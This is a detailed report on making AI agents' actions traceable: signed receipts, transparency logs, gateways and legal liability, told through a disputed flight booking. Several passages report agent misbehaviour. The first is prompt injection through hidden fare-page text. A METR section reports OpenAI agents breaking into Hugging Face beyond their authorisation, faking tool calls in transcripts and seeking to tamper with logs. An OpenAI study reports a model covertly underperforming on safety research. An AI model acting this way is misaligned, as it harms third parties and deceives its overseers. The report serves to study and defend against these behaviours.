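*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request to the IETF for a "birds of a feather" session, a meeting that tests whether enough people want to work on a subject. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft backed the request. Its goal was to form a working group, and it listed an expected attendance of about 100 people. The IETF declined it on 6 July, and the request's public history gives no reason.

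In an early response on the mailing lists, Sweeney, an engineer, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which some step uses a cookie or an API key instead of OAuth. The September draft bases its account of delegation on OAuth and its extensions.

The session took place two meetings later, at the IETF's San Francisco meeting of 14 to 20 November. The agenda excluded presentations of specific solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope and charter. Kühlewind had ten minutes to present the architecture, including the difference between logging and auditing. Other speakers had five minutes each on consumers, companies that set up cloud services, and auditing audio and text. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) mentions the session, along with the OAuth and WIMSE meetings, among the places where agent identity came up that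 week.

No vote, minutes or decision on a charter appears to have been made public by early December, and the draft will expire in March 2027 unless its authors renew it. If the IETF forms a working group, the group will still have to write the record formats, the rules for passing identifiers between companies and the profile for SCITT logs.

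## Receipts signed by the services an agent calls

A transparency log preserves false records as well as true ones, so it matters who writes them. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, argues that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt recording that interaction. Figuera compares the service to a notary, who is present at an event but independent of the person whose conduct is in question.

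### Four possible signers

Most existing receipt systems put the signing key on the operator's side. In Signet, an open-source tool, the agent signs its own calls. According to Signet's documentation, the receipt proves that the holder of the agent's key signed an intention to call a tool, but not that the server received or executed the call. The agency's agent could sign a receipt for an economy ticket and then order business class.

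The operator can instead route the agent's calls through a gateway that handles each request and signs a record of it. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a standard format for these records. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the program that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool call with a secret key that the language model never receives. The model therefore can't forge a receipt for a search it never made, but the operator still could because it has the key.

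| Signer | Who could forge a receipt | Who could withhold one |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its operator, or anyone who takes control of the agent | The agent or its operator |
| The operator's gateway | The operator | The operator, or an agent that gets around the gateway |
| The called service | The service, or a thief with its key | The service, or the log that stores the receipt |
| Agent and gateway together | The operator if it runs both, otherwise the two in collusion | Either one, or an agent that gets around the gateway |

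Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how much it matters who writes the record of an agent's actions. They studied harnesses, the programs that call tools for a model and record what happened. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They then gave one harness a hash chain and made it falsify its records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and adding an invented sentence in 14 others. The hash chain passed every check in all 28 runs, but a separate ledger kept outside the harness exposed every falsehood.

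Claude Sonnet 5 read the records carefully but flagged only 49% of those that Dai and colleagues had altered, and it also flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Comparing the records with the ledger, under rules fixed in advance, caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records as containing anything invented.

In the hardest test, the harness told the model that a failing software test had passed, so the log of messages to and from the model also contained the false result. A record of how the test program had actually finished exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. For a flight, the equivalent record would come from the airline.

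The ledger is also reliable only if its operator is honest. If the agency ran both the harness and the ledger, it could falsify both. Dai and colleagues found a partial remedy in the model provider's stored copies of the calls, which matched the ledger exactly for all 708 calls in one set of runs. The remedy is partial because a model provider has no record of what an airline sold.

### Sello, step by step

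Figuera's protocol, Sello, gives the signing key to the called service. Suppose Ortega's assistant sends the agency an order containing all three limits. If the agency used Sello, its system would do the following:

1. Check the issuer's signature on the assistant's token.
2. Carry out the order or refuse it.
3. Write a receipt.
4. Encrypt the receipt with Ortega's public key, which is in the token.
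5. Sign the encrypted receipt with the agency's own private key.
6. Send it to a public transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.

When Ortega wants to know what the assistant did, Ortega's software would:

1. Hash the token and ask the log for entries labelled with that hash.
2. Check that each entry names the log it came from, and verify its inclusion proof against a root that independent witnesses have signed.
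3. Look up the agency's public key in a registry and check the signature.
4. Decrypt the receipt with Ortega's private key.

The decrypted receipt would contain roughly this:

```
agent-identifier:   (derived from the token)
action-type:        "tools/call"
action-input-hash:  (hash of the order)
action-output-hash: (hash of the confirmation)
result-status:      "success"
timestamp:          2026-12-05T14:02:11Z
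```

The two hashes keep the receipt small, but they don't reveal the cabin or the fare. Ortega needs a copy of the order from somewhere else, perhaps from the assistant. If its hash matches the one in the receipt, the agency can hardly deny that it received "economy, refundable, under $400". (A service may add fields of its own, so an airline could include the fare conditions in readable form.)

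A matching receipt from the airline would show what the agency ordered, but Ortega might never find it. If the agency exchanged the assistant's token for a new one before calling the airline, the airline's receipt would contain the hash of the new token. Ortega would need a copy of that token to search for the receipt, and the token would also have to contain Ortega's key. If the agency used its own API key, there might be no receipt for Ortega.

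### Why the token contains the owner's key

Encryption lets a service publish receipts in a public log without revealing its customers' business. But the service needs to know whose key to use, and no directory links every agent to its owner. The agent could send the key separately, but a hijacked agent could send the attacker's key, and Ortega could not read the receipts.

Sello puts the owner's public key inside the authorisation token, so the issuer's signature covers it. If an agent or its operator replaces the key, the signature no longer verifies. Figuera searched the OAuth and token standards for an earlier example of this method and found none. The method still relies on the issuer to insert the right key.

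Anyone can see which service signed an encrypted receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. Anyone who has the token can find its receipts, but reading them requires the private key. If Ortega loses that key, nobody can read them.

### Why revocation follows the log's clock

Suppose a thief steals the airline's signing key, and the airline revokes it on 10 December. The next day, the thief signs a false receipt and dates it 5 December. A verifier that relied on that date would accept the receipt.

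Sello uses the time the log added the receipt. It rejects this one because it was logged after the revocation, and still accepts receipts logged before noon on the 10th. A forgery logged between the theft and the revocation time would still pass, and a genuine receipt that reached the log late would fail.

The rule depends on a log with a trustworthy clock. Sello's first version uses Rekor, a public log for software signatures. But according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new version of Rekor no longer returns signed timestamps, has no search index, and does not accept the type of entry that matches Sello's receipt format. Sigstore's clients now get the time from a separate service. The old version still runs, but Sigstore plans to stop accepting new entries there eventually, so Sello will need to adapt or use another log.

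### What a receipt costs

A complete Sello envelope, the signed and encrypted receipt, is 467 bytes regardless of the order's size. In runs of 1,000 receipts on an Apple M2 laptop that was also running other work, Figuera measured a median processing time of about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. Checking 100,000 receipts in a batch would take about 32 seconds of processor time.

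Those figures exclude network delay, because the test used a simulated log on the same machine. A real log is slower. Rekor's new version, for example, takes a few seconds to respond because it adds entries in batches. Figuera therefore suggests that a service answer the agent immediately and publish the receipt in the background. That would keep bookings fast, but after selling a ticket, the airline's server could crash before publishing the receipt, or the airline could decide not to publish it.

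### Genuine receipts and complete sets

Ortega can verify every receipt the log returns and still not know whether any are missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. If the agency had made a third booking without the customer's approval and left it out, its signed log would look exactly the same as one from an agency that made only two bookings, both approved. So nobody who reads only the agency's records can soundly conclude that every booking had approval. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the log's hashes don't change this, because the missing booking never entered the log.

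Disproving such a claim is much easier. The claim is false if the airline's record shows even one booking by the agency that has no approval in a complete, independent list. Zhao's proof assumes that the independent writers keep accurate records.

Receipts provide the second writer that Zhao's argument requires, but only for calls to services that issue them. If a web page hijacked the assistant and had it enter Ortega's passport number on a site that doesn't use Sello, the log would have no record of it. Ortega couldn't tell from the log whether the assistant had entered the number or done nothing. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and considers it Sello's most fundamental limitation.

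One possible remedy is a heartbeat. The token would list certain services that must issue a receipt every few seconds, whether or not the agent called them, so a gap would suggest that somebody was suppressing receipts. Figuera has not built this. At one heartbeat every ten seconds, each service would produce 8,640 receipts a day, or about 4 MB. The operator might also block the heartbeats, so Figuera suggests sending some directly to the owner. Even with no gaps, the heartbeats would not show what the agent did on a site outside the scheme.

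A more reliable remedy is to give the agent a single network exit. Dai and colleagues ran 84 sessions in which their recording proxy was the only exit, and no connection bypassed it. The ledger they stored was 2.78 times the size of the records it checked, mostly because they kept every rewritten version of some files. The 2026 design in *Bounded Agents* goes further by requiring the system to store a record before an action can run. The record then covers every action that passes through the system, but an outsider still has to trust the operator not to leave another exit open.

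*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) suggests hardware attestation of the gateway as future work, to make it harder for the operator to bypass the recorder. This would inherit the weaknesses of the hardware. In the current design, the recorder groups events into periods and links each period to the one before. An investigator can detect a missing period but not a missing event within one.

### Logs that withhold entries

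A receipt can also exist without reaching its owner. If the log contains 20 receipts for Ortega's token but returns only ten, those ten will all pass their checks even though the other ten are missing. The log's operator might be hiding the others, or the search index might have missed them. Ortega might also have searched the wrong log.

Figuera lists three remedies. The log could sign a statement that its list of matches was complete when the log had a certain number of entries. If a missing receipt turned up later, the statement would be evidence against the log. Ortega could instead download the whole log and search the copy, without relying on the operator's search results. Or services could publish each receipt in several independent logs, so that one honest log would be enough. Publishing in three logs would roughly triple the submissions and storage, and Ortega would have to search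 all three.

Downloading an entire log is impractical for most people. Transparency-Dev's *[Docs] Outline the problem statement for VIndex* (2025) notes that a log can contain terabytes of mostly irrelevant data. The project is developing a verifiable index, which works like the index of a book but also returns a proof that the list of matches is complete. A later update to its documentation describes a working prototype and a complete solution for one log, which records modules for the Go programming language. Sigstore also plans a search service with a verifiable index, but Sello doesn't yet have one.

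### Services that lie

A service can sign a false receipt. In Ortega's dispute, the airline could have received an order for economy, sold business class, and then issued a receipt with the hash of an invented business-class order. Sello would show that the airline had signed this receipt, but not that the agency had sent the order.

Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services. A purchase might involve the agency, the airline and a payment company, and a false receipt from one might conflict with the others' receipts. This works only if at least one of them is honest and observed the disputed fact. For example, a payment company could confirm the $1,900 but might not know the cabin class.

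The agency's signature on the contents of the order is better protection, because the airline can't forge it. Signet supports signatures from both the agent and the server, but its listing on the software directory Glama describes this as available "when you control both sides". Two competing companies need the second signature much more than one company that owns both programs.

A dishonest service could also issue two receipts for one event. Sello treats receipts with the same contents and the same time, to the second, as one event, but the service could put a later time on the second receipt.

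### AgentBound's countersigned receipts

AgentBound writes its record before the agent acts. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe it as a checkpoint that compares each proposed action with three sets of rules and applies the strictest result. The first set covers what the agent has permission to do. The second is a "constitution", a signed list of the owner's rules. The third comes from the website and describes the action's effects, such as whether it is reversible.

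If Ortega's constitution required approval for any nonrefundable ticket, AgentBound would hold the $1,900 order for review. The agent would sign a record of the proposed action, the versions of the rules, each judgement and the outcome. AgentBound would then sign the whole record, including the agent's signature. Neither could change the record later without invalidating a signature.

An auditor can retrieve the old rules and repeat the decision without rerunning the language model. But a rule may depend on the agent's reported confidence in its choice. If the agent overstated it, repeating the decision would give the same wrong answer.

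AgentBound can record proposals it stopped. PunkGo leaves these out, and Sello cannot record them if they never reached a service. But AgentBound's receipt shows what the checkpoint allowed, which may differ from what the airline sold. An agent that reaches the airline by another route produces no AgentBound receipt. If the agency ran both the agent and the checkpoint, it would control both keys, so the second signature would add little.

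Kaul and colleagues assume that the checkpoint and its keys are secure and that the receipts reach a tamper-evident log. They have designed a benchmark but have not yet published its results, so there is no evidence of how often AgentBound makes the right decision or how much delay it adds.

### Why a service would bother

Sello needs the companies that run the services agents call to issue receipts, and they gain little from doing so today. Figuera writes that "in 2026, that adoption is zero". Sello's Python package, released in June, lets a service issue receipts with a few lines of code, so the main obstacle is probably commercial rather than technical.

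Regulation could force services to adopt signed receipts. Figuera points to the logging requirements in the EU's AI Act, but Zhao notes that they don't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The requirements also apply only to high-risk systems, and only from December 2027. Regulators would have to add a rule to make an airline issue receipts for orders it receives from somebody else's agent.

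Payment is a more direct incentive, because a payment system could withhold the seller's money until the seller issued a receipt. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed clearing system for purchases by agents, accepts signed receipts from services as evidence but separately checks whether the seller met its obligation. That check matters to Ortega because a genuine receipt could describe the wrong ticket.

x402, a system through which programs pay for web requests, already offers receipts as an option. According to x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*, the server signs its price and payment terms before the sale and a receipt after it. The documentation promotes these as evidence for disputes, audits and "Verified Purchase" reviews. However, the receipt contains only the web address, the payer, the payment network, the time and optionally a transaction number. It doesn't contain a hash of what the server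 delivered, so an airline's receipt could look the same for an economy ticket and a business one.

Figuera also hopes that customers will pay more to deal with services that issue receipts, but expects this to develop slowly. An airline has a simpler reason to issue them, since a receipt could help show that it sold what the agency ordered. The agency has less reason, because its receipt would show that it received the limits its agent then dropped.

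Customers could therefore insist on receipts. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) tests a system in which the receiving organisation signs a receipt for each message, and a policy makes these receipts optional or compulsory. When receipts were compulsory, the verifier rejected all 50 claims that lacked one. If Ortega's assistant required receipts, it would have fewer airlines to choose from, and with Sello it would currently have none.

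## What a valid signature does not show

Suppose Ortega finds an airline that issues receipts. Nobody steals a key or a token, every company keeps accurate records, and none of the records go missing. The assistant's signed order to the agency asks for business class on Friday at up to $2,000, and the agency and the airline carry it out. Ortega still ends up with a $1,900 ticket that nobody can cancel. The records trace the purchase to the assistant, but they don't show why it wrote that order.

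### One order, four causes

At least four things could have happened before the assistant signed. Ortega may have typed only "get me there on Friday, and I need to work on the way", which the assistant took to mean business class. Ortega may have typed all three limits, and the model dropped them by mistake. A fare page may have contained hidden text telling AI agents to choose business class (a prompt injection). Or the assistant may have asked a fare-comparison agent, which wrongly reported that economy was sold out.

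Every signature would be valid in all four cases. The assistant has the right key, a genuine token that lets it book flights, and the approved software, so an attestation quote would also match. The airline's receipt would contain the hash of the same order. The cases differ only in the text the assistant received beforehand and how the model interpreted it, and the signatures cover neither.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | What could still mislead an investigator |
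|---|---|---|
| Vague request | Ortega's original message | A limit that Ortega gave in an earlier conversation or a saved preference |
| Model's mistake | A message with all three limits, and nothing in the assistant's other reading that favours business class | An influence that the investigator overlooks |
| Prompt injection | The fare page exactly as the assistant received it | The assistant may have ignored the hidden text and made a mistake anyway |
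| Misleading sub-agent | The sub-agent's signed report, and the airline's record of the seats available at that moment | The sub-agent may itself have read a false page |

Somebody has to keep this material in full. A hash can confirm that a copy of the fare page is genuine, but it can't recover a page that nobody saved. A website may also show agents a different page from the one it shows people.

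If the hidden text survives, an investigator can rerun the assistant many times with it and many times without it. Suppose the assistant orders business class in 80 of 100 runs with the text and 3 of 100 without it. If the text never prevents a wrong order, about 3 of those 80 wrong orders would have happened anyway. The chance that the text caused Ortega's order is then (80 − 3)/80, or about 96%. This is good evidence, but it is only a probability, and calculating it requires the same version of the model, which the provider may have retired.

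Even in a clear case of injection, the records do not identify the attacker. They list Ortega, the assistant, the agency and the airline, all of whom signed something or gave permission, but whoever wrote the hidden text signed nothing. It could have been the owner of the fare site, an advertiser or a stranger who posted a review there. The order was signed with the key of the assistant's operator, so the signature is evidence against the operator but not against the attacker.

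### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy. Someone who lacks the program's authority tricks the program into using it for them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler that had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. The same folder held the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which the compiler then overwrote. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

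A log of the incident would have said, correctly, that the compiler overwrote the bills using its own valid permission.

Hardy's remedy was to make users hand over a permission along with the file name. The compiler would then have tried to open the billing file with the user's permission, and failed. This is harder to arrange for an agent. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, points out that a language model processes tool descriptions and conversation text as one undifferentiated sequence of tokens. Ortega's limits and the fare page reach the model the same way, so the software around the model cannot reliably tell which of them led to an order, or whose permission the order should use.

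### Attacks that stay within an agent's permissions

*Bounded Agents* assumes that somebody will eventually fool an agent, and tries to limit the damage. Its gateway, which runs outside the model, checks each proposed action against six conditions, including the agent's permissions, the declared task and what the agent has already done in the session. For example, an agent might have permission to read confidential files and to email outsiders. If the operator has listed that pair as forbidden, the gateway refuses the email once the agent has read a confidential file.

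A short proof shows that this works for combinations. Suppose each outcome the operator wants to prevent requires a pair of actions that is on the operator's list, and the gateway handles requests one at a time. Then no permitted sequence can produce any of these outcomes, because the gateway would have refused whichever action completed the pair. The proof doesn't cover harm that takes only one action.

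The August 2026 tests of this design used three public collections of attacks on agents: InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench (ASB) and AgentDojo.

| Collection | Type of attack | Succeeded without the gateway | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB | Disruptive (200 tools) | 100% | 0% |
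| ASB | Stealthy (200 tools) | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulating entries such as calendar events | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The InjecAgent and ASB tests assume that the model obeys the attacker and measure only whether the gateway would stop the resulting call. The AgentDojo test ran a live model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of task and attack. The 100% figures therefore don't mean that real models always obey attackers.

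The 60.4% matters most for Ortega. In those roughly 308 cases, the attack needed a single action that the agent already had permission to take. Stopping them would require checking the details of the call, such as the payee or the fare class, and the design leaves that to other software. *Bounded Agents* also says explicitly that it doesn't try to stop a compromised agent from making a poor choice within its permissions and its declared task. Buying a $1,900 ticket with permission to buy tickets is that kind of choice.

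The AgentDojo results support this. Eighteen attacks got past the gateway, and in 14 of them the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, usually creating a calendar event. No manipulation got through in the travel setting, but only because those attacks called for a different type of action from the user's task. Ortega asked for a flight booking and got one, so the gateway would have had no such difference to detect.

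The gateway records each action before letting it run, so a successful attack would leave a complete record in which every check had passed. An investigator could read "business, non-refundable" in the record but could not tell from it whether the user wanted the order or a stranger had planted it.

The 0% success rates depend on somebody having foreseen every dangerous combination. When one pair was missing from the InjecAgent list, the success rate for stealing data rose from 0% to 39.9%. The lists were tailored to each collection, so an operator facing unknown attackers should expect worse results. The gateway also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed. Over 949 test combinations in AgentDojo, that share fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when the test simulated a person approving the actions that needed approval.

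### Do identity, verified computation and auditing suffice together?

Zhou makes a stronger claim for records and sets out three requirements. For identity, an agent's certificate must cover its model and its complete list of tools, so that any change invalidates the certificate. For verified computation, somebody must be able to use secure hardware, a cryptographic proof or a rerun to confirm that the declared model produced the output. For auditing, both parties must sign a record of each interaction, and a hash chain must link the records.

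Zhou then lists twelve attacks and works out which would succeed if a requirement were missing:

| Missing requirement | Attacks that succeed | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 6 | Quietly adding a tool, replacing a tool's code, granting a sub-agent too much authority, forging a certificate chain, delegating too many times, pooling several agents' credentials |
| Verified computation | 3 | Substituting another model, shifting blame, planting a malicious link in the output |
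| Auditing | 4 | Altering evidence, shifting blame, and two forms of prompt injection |
| None | 0 | |

Nine of the twelve attacks succeed without identity and verified computation, ten without identity and auditing, and six without verified computation and auditing. The last total is six rather than seven because blame shifting is on the lists for both requirements. Zhou concludes that only the three requirements together prevent all twelve attacks.

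That conclusion depends on reading "close off" loosely. Zhou's evaluation classes the two prompt injections as "traced", meaning that they succeed and an investigator finds the hostile text afterwards. Tracing could distinguish an injection from a model's mistake, but Ortega would still have the wrong ticket. Zhou also ran seven attacks, none of them prompt injections, against a live group of five agents and detected them all, with no false alarms in 90 clean runs.

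A rerun also may not catch the malicious link. Zhou expects the rerun to produce a harmless output that differs from the original. That should happen if somebody swapped the model or edited the output. But if hidden text in the input caused the model to add the link, a rerun on the same input would probably add it again, and the check would pass.

Zhou is also inconsistent about what is needed to resolve blame shifting. The table of missing requirements lists verified computation, but according to a later table, identity and auditing are enough. The later table is probably right for Ortega's purposes, since signatures show which company sent each message without anyone having to rerun a model.

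A larger problem is that all twelve items on the list are attacks, while two of the four explanations for Ortega's ticket involve no attacker. If the approved model misreads a clear request, its identity is still correct, its tools are unchanged, the audit record is accurate, and a rerun that repeats the mistake counts as successful verification.

Reruns have limits even for detecting a swapped model. Zhou gave nine models the same prompts repeatedly, at the setting that should make their output least random, and measured the share of characters that matched between runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987, but Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.169, not far above the average of 0.114 between different models.

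Passing many checks gives a statistical guarantee. If a substituted model would fail the check on a fraction *p* of requests, its chance of passing *n* independent checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*),

which is about 4.5% for *n* = 100. So after 100 successful checks, an auditor can be 99% confident that the model running would fail on no more than 4.5% of similar requests. An attacker who wanted to misbehave only on expensive Friday flights could stay within that margin.

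Zhou proves a related result about chains of agents. If nobody can verify one agent in the middle, verifying the later ones shows only that they correctly processed what they received. In the misleading sub-agent example, rerunning the assistant would confirm that it responded to "economy is sold out" as its model normally does. Someone would have to check the airline's records to find out whether economy was sold out.

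### What investigators could establish about the Hugging Face break-in

Investigators had unusually rich records of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on a copy of an unauthorised message board, where about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

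The researchers could trace most acts to a single agent. They searched the transcripts for the source of 100 randomly chosen messages and found the exact action behind 93, traced six more to an agent but not to a particular action, and could not place the last one. The transcripts did not record times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was about nine hours off.

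OpenAI supplied all of this data. METR saw no sign of redaction in the transcripts but had to rely partly on OpenAI's assurances. An independent log of hashes would have made those assurances easier to check.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, agents had faked tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while another ran. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" was followed by "SPOOFTEST". The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. If OpenAI had signed every transcript as it was written, the signatures on these false entries would have been valid.

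The agents devised their own signature system after one admitted on the board, on 13 July, that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents began posting public keys beside their names and signing important messages, and by the end of the day 19 agents had signed 429 messages. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but not that the writer had any right to give orders. None of these agents had authority from OpenAI to attack anyone. METR found one agent that acted on a "signed" instruction apparently without checking the signature.

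Working out why the agents took part was much harder than working out which of them did. METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and label every motive they found:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that scored their test | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' attempts | 89 |
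| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several motives, and METR did not have time to check the labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the reading, was also one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had lied.

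The written reasoning was still the best evidence of what the agents knew. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A record of its actions could show that it went beyond its task, but only the reasoning shows that it recognised this. A signature can prove that the agent produced those words at that time, but they may leave out what actually drove its choice.

Some questions about motive need experiments. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced its behaviour. Both questions were outside the scope of the August report. METR also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away after the incident. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented reruns that could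 distinguish between possible causes.

### Poor work with an accurate record

An agent can also do harm by not trying very hard. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research on making models more capable. OpenAI's monitoring mostly failed to detect the behaviour.

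A signed record of the task could accurately list every file the model opened, every test it ran and the work it handed in, without showing whether the model could have done better. The company might detect poor effort by comparing many runs of similar tasks that it had described in different ways. If the model abandoned a solution in a single run, that could equally be an honest misjudgement.

Detailed records would still help in some cases. If the model claimed that a test had failed when it hadn't, the test program's record could show that the claim was false. But if an agent stops early and says nothing false about it, there is no false claim for the records to expose. In the flight case, the agency's agent might compare fares at three airlines when it could have compared forty. All three airlines would sign genuine receipts, and Ortega would have no reason to suspect that a fourth had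 a ticket for $312.

### What the builders of such records claim

Most designers of these systems don't promise to explain an agent's behaviour. Zhou writes that the framework governs an agent's identity and capabilities and leaves the content of data flows to other methods. *Bounded Agents* lists solving alignment as a non-goal. Kühlewind and Birkholz also exclude the alignment of the underlying model from their audit design.

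They argue that records narrow a dispute, and in Ortega's case the records narrow it a great deal. At the start, any of three companies might have been at fault, or Ortega might have been lying. The signed orders clear the agency and the airline, which leaves Ortega and the assistant's operator to argue over one step, with the original message as the main evidence. If the operator is responsible either way, they may not need to settle whether the model made a mistake or a web page misled it.

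Records might also deter misconduct, but the Hugging Face transcripts give reason to doubt that they deter agents directly. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their test in the intended way, though OpenAI had not set up any such check. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts, and some risked ending their own runs by experimenting to find out how.

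Companies are probably easier to deter. An agency that knows its signed orders will be on file has a reason to test its agent against hidden text and vague requests before a customer complains.

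## Legal responsibility, evidence and privacy

A court cannot order Ortega's assistant to refund $1,900, because software is not a legal person. The court has to connect what the assistant did to a person or company. The main American rules for doing this in contract cases are more than 25 years old.

### Contracts made by software

US states drew up the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, because older laws often assumed that a contract was on paper. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. In UETA, an "electronic agent" is any program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the version in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. So if an agency's program buys from an airline's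 program, the agency cannot escape the purchase by showing that no employee saw the order.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule but requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and lets anyone prove this "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure works. A signed order or a delegation token is therefore evidence of whose act it was, which the other side can contest with its own evidence.

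Under UETA's official comments, an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset instructions, but they foresaw that artificial intelligence might let programs act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt. If the assistant is only a tool, Ortega may not be able to argue, as an employer could about a human employee, that it exceeded its authority.

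In 2024 Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot, which had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$812.

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, is a more recent attempt at general rules. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties agreed on. If there is none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. But under Article 8, broadly, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not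 expect it.

Article 8 would give Ortega's signed limits a legal use. If the assistant orders business class and attaches a mandate that allows only economy, the agency has reason to know that something has gone wrong. US contract law reaches a similar result through the doctrine of mistake, which can release a party from a contract if the other side had reason to notice the party's error.

The likely results in the flight case are as follows, though consumer law, card rules and the companies' own terms could change any of them.

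| What happened | Is Ortega bound to buy the ticket? | Who probably bears the $1,900 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant ordered business class, and the agency saw no limits | Probably | Ortega, perhaps with a claim against the assistant's provider |
| The assistant ordered business class but attached a mandate for economy | Probably not | The agency |
| The agency's agent dropped the limits | Probably not | The agency, which is still bound to the airline |
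| The airline's agent received an order for economy and sold business class | Probably not | The airline |
| Ortega approved the ticket and regretted it | Yes | Ortega |

Under UETA, a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the result if the agent gave no chance to correct it. This rule would help if Ortega mistyped a date on the agency's website, but it does not clearly cover an error made by Ortega's own assistant.

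The agency and the airline could avoid much of the uncertainty by agreeing in advance whose records count. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are working with UNCITRAL to draft standard terms for this kind of relationship, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The May version is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not approved, and it covers only contracts between businesses.

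### Harm to people outside the contract

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. That person had no contract with the user or the agent's provider, so any claim would have to be based on tort law, which covers wrongs outside contracts, or on a statute.

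According to Axios, the main disagreement is whether companies should pay for all harm their agents cause (strict liability) or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions (negligence). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit writes in *Agentic AI Part II* that negligence may come to dominate because it is flexible. In a negligence case, a court might look at how carefully a company chose its AI vendor, which a log of the agent's actions would not show.

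Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or blame somebody else. Srinivasan (2026) objects that the law assumes a simple line from developer to deployer to user, and wants lawmakers to require traceability before harms force courts to improvise. Ortega's case involves three agents and at least three companies, so each company could still blame the others even though AB 316 would stop it from arguing that its software acted autonomously.

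The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, imposes strict liability for defective software, including AI, and lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, so a company gains little by withholding its logs. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the price of an unwanted ticket that an AI agent bought. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

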